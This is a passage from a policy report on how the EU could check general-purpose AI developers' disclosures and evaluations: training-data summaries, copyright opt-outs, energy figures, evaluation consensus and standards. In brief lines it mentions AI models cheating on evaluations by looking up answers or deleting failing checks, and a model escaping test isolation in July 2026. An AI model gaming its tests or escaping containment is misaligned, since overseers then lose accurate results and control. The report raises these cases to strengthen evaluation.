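| Public summary of training content | Mostly, but less so for data from other companies | Yes | Its completeness as a form, but rarely its truth |
| Copyright holders' refusals | Yes, if it kept records of its crawling | Partly | Partly, from websites' own logs |
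| Energy used in training | Yes, or it can estimate it | The unit is clear, but the boundary isn't | Yes, with meter readings |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | Partly | Partly, because those firms can test it |
| Incident reports | Only for incidents it noticed | Partly | Reported incidents are much easier to check than missing ones |

### Architecture and training

The AI Act's annex on technical documentation requires developers to document the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and main design choices, including the reasons for those choices. Engineers need most of this information to build the model. The Code of Practice provides a documentation form, and Bisconti and Galisai think technical standards could also fix the content and format of the sections on data, training, evaluation and later changes.

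An official with access to the weights can count the parameters. The official can't observe the training, which is over by then, but can check whether the developer's figures are consistent. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 15 days. If the logs show 40 days, either the chips ran at less than a fifth of their top speed or the documentation leaves out some of the training. The official wouldn't know which, but could ask the developer to explain the difference.

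The reasons a developer gives for its decisions are harder to check than the numbers it reports. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. An official could then check whether a developer had recorded each decision, but not whether the recorded reason was the real one.

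### The template for training content

The most detailed common form is the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from:

- Public datasets: the developer names each one that makes up more than 3% of its public data of that type, such as text or images.
- Commercially licensed data: it says whether it has any, and of what type.
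- Other private datasets: it names the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and describes the rest in general terms.
- Scraped websites: it names its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), gives the dates of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content.
- User data: it describes the products that the data came from.
- Synthetic data: it names the AI models that generated the data, if they are on the market.

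The developer gives the total size only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model may have had 10,000 times as much text as another in the same band. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that band corresponds to between 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the public summary cannot be used to check the developer's compute figure. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting such ranges.

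The list of domains is more demanding. A large developer that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them. A small or medium-sized one would have to list only 1,000, because its requirement is 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. A novelist's personal website would probably be on neither list. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but answering is voluntary. The AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but it won't check individual works.

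### What developers disclose in practice

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template for these summaries into 242 checks. They scored each check as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones. They then averaged the results into one score for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (how easily readers can find and understand the information). In January 2026 they found only four summaries, none from a leading developer, and one Microsoft document that resembled a summary.

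| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote in its document that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria did well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. The scores therefore reflect how well a developer completed the form more than how much a reader learns about the data. One person scored each summary and a second verified the result, so it is unknown how closely two independent scorers would agree.

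The template lets developers answer largely in prose. Blankvoort and colleagues found that this made the summaries laborious to compare, and they think a more structured form would have made assessment much simpler. This is a good argument for a more detailed rule, since it would help whoever checks the answers.

The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, keeps a public tracker of these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for early August. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but lacked it. Summaries made up roughly two-thirds of the entries both times, so the larger total doesn't show that enforcement improved compliance. The comparison is rough, because one summary can cover several models and the group may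 have searched more widely. Progress was clearer among Chinese developers. In August the group had found a summary from only one, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published theirs too.

The tracker gives every graded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta model a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to small or publicly funded European projects, such as Pleias and Apertus. In August, no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so readers couldn't look up the pages. An inspector can find omissions like these without seeing any training data.

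*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers disclosure more broadly. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular items, such as the crawler's name or the energy used in the final training run. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't judge whether test answers had leaked into the training data.

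The average was 58 in 2024. The researchers have since changed many indicators and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall, but most companies they had scored before did worse.

A high score on the index doesn't imply compliance with the AI Act. The AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries includes four models from IBM and two from Writer, both among the index's top three companies. IBM seems willing to disclose a great deal, so secrecy is an unlikely explanation for its missing summaries.

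### Copyright holders' refusals

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved that right. For online works, rightsholders must make the reservation machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations.

The best-established signal is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may visit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as a formal specification in 2022. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to follow it, along with other suitable protocols. But robots.txt was designed to control access to pages, and many website owners want to appear in search results without supplying training data. Owners who want to refuse only AI crawlers must also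 know the crawlers' names, and some developers, including Mistral, had left these out of their summaries in August.

Newer protocols separate these uses. The TDM Reservation Protocol, for example, lets website owners reserve their rights against data mining specifically, and in 2025 an IETF working group began developing a common vocabulary for preferences about AI. The Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on which protocols developers should recognise. In its template, the Commission asks developers which protocols they honoured but doesn't prescribe any.

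A refusal attached to a web address doesn't protect copies elsewhere. Suppose a novelist bars all AI crawlers from their website, but a fan posts a chapter on a forum that allows them. A crawler that follows both sites' rules will still collect the chapter. A developer can also get the chapter by downloading a dataset that somebody else compiled before the novelist barred crawlers.

Rightsholders could put the refusal in the file, but it is lost when someone copies only the text. A registry could instead hold digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each work. A developer would check data from any source against the registry. Exact fingerprints miss a copy with one changed comma, while looser ones may flag reviews that quote the work.

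A law could require a developer's crawler to obey robots.txt and to save a copy of that file with each page it downloads. Developers can easily do this, and a website owner can compare the record with the site's visitor logs if the crawler used its real name. A duty to exclude every copy of a work whose owner has refused its use would be much harder to meet, because the developer would have to find all the copies.

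### Whether a model learned from a particular text

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem. The usual method, membership inference, tests whether a model predicts a text unusually well, as it might if it had trained on it. But a model can also predict ordinary prose well without having seen it, and a text that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave little trace. Duan et al. (2024) tried several such methods on models with known training data and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings.

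The false alarm rate of these methods is also difficult to estimate. Researchers need comparable texts that the model definitely hasn't seen, and the obvious candidates are texts published after its training. Those differ from older texts in vocabulary and subject, so a method may seem to detect training data when it is only detecting when the texts were written.

Word-for-word reproduction of long passages is much stronger evidence that a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce passages of 50 tokens at least half the time. This is convincing evidence that Meta trained on the text, but it doesn't show which copy Meta used or whether it had permission. The models in the study had memorised far less of most other books, so a failure to reproduce a book doesn't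 prove that the developer left it out of the training data.

Publishers can prepare better evidence by planting a random sentence in a text before publishing it. A tester later compares it with 999 random sentences generated in the same way but never published. If the model wasn't trained on the planted sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will be the most predictable of the 1,000 for that model. This test has a known rate of false alarms, but it may miss many real cases. Meeus and colleagues found in 2024 that, with a small model, the method detected only long sequences repeated many times, with an AUROC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance). Developers often remove repeated text before training, and the method can't help with books already in circulation.

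Officials could also ask for the dataset and search it. If the developer had calculated a cryptographic fingerprint of the files when it trained the model, officials could tell whether it had altered them since. They still couldn't tell whether it had also trained the model on other files. To rule that out, they would need proof that the finished model was trained only on the declared data, perhaps by repeating parts of the training. Reuel and colleagues list this kind of proof as another open problem, along with ways for outsiders to examine datasets without breaching privacy.

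### Energy used in training

Engineers can measure electricity accurately, so the difficulty is deciding what to include. A simple estimate is

energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × overhead.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 23 days (552 hours), about enough to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The percentages in the table are assumptions.

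| What the estimate includes | Calculation | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 10,000 × 0.7 kW × 552 hours | 3.9 |
| The rest of the servers and the network, at 50% more | 3.9 × 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Cooling and power losses in the data centre, at 20% more | 5.8 × 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Experiments and failed runs, at as much again | 7.0 × 2 | 13.9 |

The developer could truthfully report 3.9 or 13.9 gigawatt-hours for the same model. A sentence in the rule stating what to count would remove this difference, but more precise measurement wouldn't. The Commission can already supply that sentence under Article 53. Developers that rent their chips may also need the data centre's overhead figure from its owner.

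A 2024 disclosure by AI21 Labs shows the ambiguity. The company reported 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for its model, according to a footnote by Wan and colleagues. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 9.5 to 12.7 gigawatt-hours, more than the 7.0 in the table for a single training run. AI21 may have had less efficient chips or counted more activities, but we can't tell which from the figures alone. Its estimate of carbon emissions ran from 2 to 300 tonnes, a far wider range than its energy estimate. Emissions also depend on how the electricity was generated, so a rule on carbon would need further definitions. By 2025, AI21 no longer disclosed any of the three figures.

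### Information for other firms, and incident reports

Firms that build on a model need to know its licence, permitted uses, input formats and maximum input length. The developer has this information, and the firms can check much of it by using the model. Statements about what the model can't do are less reliable, because they depend on evaluations. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for these firms, so officials may hear about bad documentation from people who have tried to use it.

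A developer can report only the incidents it notices. The Code of Practice gives signatories between two and fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. They have two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and ten after learning of a death. Officials can easily check whether a developer met the deadline once they know when it learned of the incident. But a company that monitors its models closely will probably find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a low count may reflect weak monitoring.

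The summer's incidents suggest that a common form would help. The AI Office considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. A form could require all three answers from the start. Bisconti and Galisai also recommend logs with synchronised clocks and tamper protection, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

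### Keeping records and proving them true

Developers can already meet most record-keeping duties, including those covering dataset versions, robots.txt files, chip hours and the settings of each test. It is much harder for outsiders to prove that the records are true and complete, particularly for training data. Lawmakers can require the records before this problem is solved, provided they don't treat a completed form as proof that the information in it is true.

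Records are easy to make during training but may be impossible to recover later. For models released before August 2025, the Commission lets developers leave gaps in their summaries if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that companies often describe improvised decisions afterwards as an orderly process. A list of sources also doesn't explain why a developer chose them. A rule could therefore require developers to write dated notes of important decisions as they make them.

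Dated records also make lying riskier, because a developer that hid a training run would have to falsify its chip logs, electricity figures and data records so that they all matched. An employee could still expose the hidden run through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. Officials can check these two by examining logs and rerunning tests, which is easier than checking training data.

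### Trade secrets and small developers

Developers object that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets. California's training-data law requires a "high-level summary" across twelve categories. xAI argues that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and by compelling speech. A federal court denied xAI's challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing, according to Orr. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to be vague.

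The Commission asks for less detail where secrecy matters more. Its template doesn't require the exact mix of data, which is probably more valuable to competitors than the names of public websites. Developers can also give confidential details to the AI Office and publish only a summary. This protects secrets, but novelists can't use those details to check whether a developer copied their books.

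Small developers have fewer staff to fill in forms and often rely on data that other companies collected. Bisconti and Galisai warn that standards requiring complete control over all data would block legitimate development, and recommend demanding more evidence where the risk is greater. But the best summaries come from small developers. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers who assessed the summaries, argues that well-funded companies should be able to manage them too. The small developers that published early may be unusually committed to openness, so their success doesn't show that the work is easy for everyone. Still, the Apertus team told the researchers that the checks used in the assessment could help small developers complete the form, which suggests that precise questions can make compliance easier.

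The Commission also reduces the work for companies that modify an existing model by requiring them to describe only the data they added. Bielik's developers, for instance, started from a Mistral model. But if the original model has no summary, most of the training data may remain undescribed.

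## What evaluators and standards bodies agree on, and what they do not

The European Commission could write a common form for training data because developers already had the facts to put in it. A common form for testing is harder, because evaluators would first have to agree on what a good test is. They can agree at three levels of detail:

- on a principle, for example that developers should test for dangerous abilities before release;
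- on a procedure, for example that testers should not report a score on the same questions they used to improve the prompt;
- on a number, for example the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

For the imaginary VirusLab duty, lawmakers could write levels 2 and 3 once experts agreed on principles. Level 4 would also need agreed procedures, and level 5 would need agreed numbers.

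### What experts support

Experts agreed on principles early. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society what the companies building the most capable AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the companies should adopt each of five practices: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, third-party audits and restrictions on how people use a model. The researchers chose whom to ask, so the figure doesn't represent the whole field. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI Act and the Code of Practice contain most of these practices in some form.

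In a survey the following year, 76 experts, including specialists in biological weapons, critical infrastructure and discrimination, judged how well 27 measures would reduce systemic risks. Three measures had more than 60% agreement for every type of risk: incident reporting combined with sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The question was harder to agree with than the one asked in 2023, so the results don't show that support had fallen. Someone can think that companies should commission audits and still doubt that audits would prevent a particular harm.

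The experts surveyed in 2024 also considered a broad range of the measures technically feasible. But they were judging audits in general, and neither survey established which test an auditor should run or what result should stop a release. Opinions differ on these details, and in 2025 no biosecurity evaluation had consensus support. Even Schuett, a year after the 2023 survey, advised lawmakers to keep testing requirements abstract.

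### What ten governments agree on

Government evaluators have gone further than the surveys, since they have to run tests themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose companies build the best open-weight models, does not belong to it. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists:

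- Evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.
- They should explain their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results.
- They should match the test conditions to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
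- They should report each evaluation separately and describe how they drew out the model's abilities.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, for example by including estimates of uncertainty and using realistic software around the model.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

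None of these eight includes a number, but several contain a procedure that an inspector could check. For example, an inspector could see whether a report includes a margin of error, or use a dated plan to check whether the evaluators stated their purpose in advance. Others are principles, such as the advice to consider different cultures.

NIST announced the list in the United States on 13 February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which calls the consensus "preliminary" and describes American participation as a way to promote innovation and reflect American values. The ten governments' agreement on how to report a test therefore doesn't commit them to the same view of what regulators should do with the result.

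The members and the AI industry also identified five open questions:

- Should an evaluation use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured property could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators prioritise when they lack money, staff or time?
- Which details should they publish, and which could help someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it?

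The question about risk models is the most awkward for the EU, which belongs to the network. The Code of Practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but the network has not settled when an evaluation needs a risk model. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because some evaluations, such as a public mathematics benchmark, can be useful without a risk model, even though a developer can hardly assess the risk of a biological attack without one.

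### The guidance of July 2026

By July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had turned part of this consensus into *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep complete logs and record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the code and all the settings. If a language model marks the answers, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online or deleting the checks that its program fails. The guidance also describes preregistration (writing and approving the evaluation plan before having access to the model) as best practice.

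An inspector could check nearly all of this from files, so ten governments have in effect agreed on enough procedure for a level 4 rule about running benchmarks. But the guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software or another model marks the answers, and mainly those that others have already built. The network left out several other kinds of work that developers need to do to comply with Article 55.

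| Left out of the guidance | Why a developer needs it under Article 55 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming of safeguards | The article explicitly requires adversarial testing. |
| Tests of agents | Cyberattacks and loss of control involve models that take many steps with tools. |
| Tests of a model's tendencies | Loss of control depends on what a model is inclined to do as well as on what it can do. |
| Human uplift studies | They measure whether a model actually helps people do something dangerous. |
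| Assessment by specialists | Some professional-level work in biology or cybersecurity needs an expert to judge it. |
| Interpretation of results | The developer has to assess the risk, and a score is only evidence about it. |

The omissions don't prove that the members disagree. The network appears to have started with the easiest kind of test to standardise, which is sensible for a first document. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other organisations' advice, including METR's on agents and RAND's on uplift studies, but the network's ten governments haven't adopted that advice as their own. A legislator who copied the guidance into law would therefore have detailed rules for benchmarks and almost nothing on the methods that come closest to measuring systemic risk.

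Individual members have since tried to answer three of the five open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, with realistic environments and measures of how an AI system reached its result. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as hazardous test questions or ways around safeguards. France's institute recommended that evaluators with few resources first ask which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find a signal. These are the views of single institutes, and the network's own guidance still treats the choice of priorities as an open question. The members plan to work on more best practices next, particularly for agents.

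### Agreement among companies, and the missing numbers

Companies also seem to agree on many procedures, at least in outline. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared companies' published documents with the safety commitments in a draft of the Code and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. These passages show that the companies describe such practices, not that they follow them or carry them out in the same way. For example, five companies could all promise to draw out a model's full ability but put very different amounts of work into it.

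There is much less agreement on numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group, brought experts together to discuss risk tiers, the levels at which a company tightens its precautions. It found that organisations had taken "divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches", which made it hard to compare developers or see the overall risk. It accepted that this variety had helped companies experiment, but recommended a more standardised approach.

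Nor did the network's guidance supply a pass mark, which would in any case be as much a political decision as a technical one.

### What the lists of open problems have in common

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates leading models, has published its own list of 21 unanswered questions. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, groups them under three topics: whether measurements are valid, how to interpret them, and how to measure the effects of AI in real settings. It says that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

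Several topics appear both on this list and among the network's areas of consensus. The network's members agree on reporting uncertainty and strengthening validity, but Keller and colleagues ask how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate uncertainty, and how to strengthen validity. A politician who reads only the list of consensus areas could easily overestimate how far the science has advanced.

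Work published in 2026 partly answers some of the American questions. NIST's guide to benchmark statistics helps with margins of error, Active Site's trial gave a first estimate of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory, and the network now recommends a procedure for checking AI judges. Keller and colleagues also ask how to use information from inside a model, but evaluators still have no common method for doing so.

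Researchers still know little about how well pre-release tests predict risk after release. This is the most important question for Article 55, and they can study it only by following models after release and comparing the outcomes with the test results.

The taxonomy by Reuel and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024, is broader than the American list because it covers everything technical that governments need to oversee AI. It sorts the problems by six capacities that governments and outside experts lack.

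| Capacity | What has changed since 2024 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing models | Government institutes have run three joint exercises and agreed on guidance for benchmarks. | Agreed tests for the main systemic risks |
| Getting access | The Commission can demand as much access as a developer's own employees have. | Ways for other outsiders to examine data without breaching privacy |
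| Verifying claims | Officials can rerun tests and compare logs. | Proof that a developer trained a model only on the data it declared |
| Securing models | The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity. | Reliable isolation during tests, as the escape of July 2026 showed |
| Turning legal goals into technical steps | The EU has a Code of Practice and a template for training data. | Harmonised standards and agreed limits |
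| Monitoring the industry | The EU and California require incident reports, and New York will from January 2027. | A way to count the incidents that developers don't notice or report |

Much of the movement in the middle column came from legislators and officials rather than from new technical methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, appeared in February 2026 and is a more recent catalogue of open problems than *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

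### "State of the art" as a legal device

Lawmakers who can't specify a method may instead require the best one available. Article 55 does this when it calls for evaluations "reflecting the state of the art". Lawyers call such wording a dynamic reference, because what it requires changes as technology develops, without any amendment to the law. But this means developers can't find out what the law requires just by reading it.

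In German law, how strict a technical requirement is depends on its exact wording. In a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels. "Generally accepted rules of technology" are those that most practitioners already follow. The "state of technology", which English texts usually translate as "state of the art", refers to more advanced methods that needn't be widespread yet. The "state of science and technology" is the strictest, because it requires whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If nobody can build them yet, the authorities must refuse permission to operate the plant rather than accept less protection.

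The Code of Practice defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". That sounds close to the strictest German level, but neither the Code nor the Act explains how a method gets to the forefront or who decides. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the think tank The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tries to answer these questions. It mainly argues that developers' own acceptance of a method may make it a best practice, but that a state-of-the-art method needs support from a wider group of experts, for example through peer review or independent reproduction. Anyone can propose such a method, including a university or a charity.

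Eder and colleagues set three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- Availability: developers must be able to adopt the method now. They may keep some details secret if publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- Proportionality: the method should offer the best effectiveness for its burden. If a risk is high or uncertain, precaution can justify a more demanding method.
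- Verifiability: people other than the developer must be able to examine the evidence, which means clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results.

The availability criterion brings the Code's definition back towards the middle German level, since no developer would have to use a method that doesn't work yet. The proportionality criterion resembles the Pareto frontier Mougan and colleagues use to compare evaluations, and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to judge how effective each method is.

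The memo also proposes a process in which the AI Office would look for gaps in current practice, for example after a new risk emerged. Companies, academics and others would then submit evidence for methods that might fill the gap, through secure channels if necessary. The AI Office would decide whether a method met the criteria, with advice from its panel of independent scientists in difficult cases, and announce the result. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo, recommends a public register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

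### A dispute between a developer and a university

A hypothetical dispute shows what the criteria can and can't settle. A developer and a university group have each designed a test of whether a model would help novices with laboratory work on viruses. The developer uses secret questions. The university group asks the model to plan experiments, has specialists mark the plans, and publishes its procedure. Both have tried their tests on ten older models. Trials with people have already shown that three of the ten help novices and seven don't.

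| | Developer's questions | University's planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful models it flags | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Other models it flags | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Cost per model | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Laboratories that have reproduced the results | None | Two |

Both methods are available, provided the developer shares enough for other companies to use its questions. Only the university's test can be verified so far, so the AI Office would have to prefer it. The developer could make its own test verifiable too by letting an independent laboratory run the secret questions.

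If that laboratory confirmed the results, both tests would meet the verifiability criterion, and the decision would depend on proportionality. The developer's test is cheaper and missed no dangerous models, but it raised false alarms about most of the harmless ones. The university's test raised fewer false alarms but missed a dangerous model. Which is more effective depends on whether a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary delay, and by how much. A regulator taking a precautionary approach would favour the developer's test, but a developer whose harmless model failed it could reasonably object.

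Three correct detections out of three are also weak evidence. A test that catches only 37% of dangerous models would still have a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the developer's perfect record does not rule out a test that misses most dangerous models.

Combining the tests would cost more than using the university's test alone and would still clear the dangerous model that the university's test misses. If the AI Office required the developer's questions for all ten models and the university's test only for the eight they flagged, the total would be 10 × €100,000 + 8 × €300,000 = €3.4 million. Running the university's test on all ten would cost €3 million.

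The criteria are most useful for ruling out claims that nobody outside a company can check. To choose between two methods that both meet them, the AI Office would still need judgement and a reason that could survive a legal challenge. A register would at least make the outcome predictable, because developers could look up which method counted as the state of the art on the day they ran their tests. It would work like a set of detailed rules that officials could change without going back to Parliament, but they would have to update it far more often than they have updated the compute threshold.

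### Why general-purpose models have no harmonised standard

In Europe, harmonised standards usually supply the technical detail of a law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that legislators expected technical experts to describe state-of-the-art methods in standards and to update the standards as the methods changed. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the authorities then have to prove that the company broke the law.

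The European Commission can ask standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that its request, first issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, covers the requirements for high-risk systems. The request doesn't include a standard for general-purpose models, so the standards bodies are not late in producing one.

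This was deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first and start on standards only after feedback from its use. According to Bertuzzi, companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and technology could make the standards less relevant by then. The advantage of the Commission's approach is that a committee that starts after two years of enforcement will know which parts of the Code developers could follow and which they interpreted in incompatible ways. The disadvantage is that developers must go without a presumption of compliance for several more years.

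The choice also prevents the Commission from writing its own "common specifications", which Article 41 of the Act as adopted in 2024 allows where standards are missing. The Commission can use this power only if it has first asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate.

### What happened to the high-risk standards

The standards for high-risk systems give some idea of how long the work takes. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. In October 2025, after long delays, they asked the committee to form a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

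On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management in companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and it came about three years after the Commission's original request. The agreement is therefore on how a company organises its work, not on the score a system must achieve.

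Disagreement about detail contributed to the difficulties. European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The Commission also said that the finished standards must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that their tests must be reproducible and suitable for demonstrating compliance objectively. It added that the requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

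A standard for general-purpose models would struggle to meet these criteria today. The Code lets each developer choose its tests and thresholds, and the criteria are meant to remove that discretion. The Code's commitment to give test teams adequate resources concerns the company rather than the product, so it might not carry over either. The committee would also have to standardize the test settings that made the national institutes' scores diverge. The Commission may interpret its criteria flexibly, but the Code probably can't become a standard without changes to its content.

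In October 2026, the Commission proposed to speed up standard-setting in every industry. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the changes would cut the average time from six years to four. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to show compliance until the full standard is finished, and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. Even at the faster average, a standard requested in January 2027 would arrive in January 2031, so interim documents could matter more for AI than the shorter average.

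### Who writes the standards

Members of the joint committee write the drafts in private. The committee's rules say that working documents should stay within the bodies involved, and participants may not reveal who else took part or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect without enough openness.

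The campaign group and the Commission disagree about who the committee's members are. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the campaign group's count, in which 54 of 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two sides may have classified self-employed consultants differently, or some groups may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders can't settle this because the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

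The Commission defends a central role for industry by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is convincing when a committee decides how to store test logs, but would be much less so if it had to decide how much help with biological weapons a model may give. Companies would then be helping to set the level of risk that everyone else has to accept.

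The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested several ways to do so. The Commission's October proposal would introduce transparency requirements and oblige standards bodies to give small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities effective representation.

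## The case for detailed duties before measurement matures

Europe may not have a technical standard for general-purpose models before 2030, and governments have to decide what to require of developers in the meantime. People who want detailed rules sooner can accept that experts have not agreed on how to measure the main risks and still reject the argument for waiting. They can dispute premise 1, that a detailed duty is justified only if it reveals or reduces the risk, or premise 4, that fixing an inadequate measure in law does more harm than leaving the method open.

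### Duties that produce evidence

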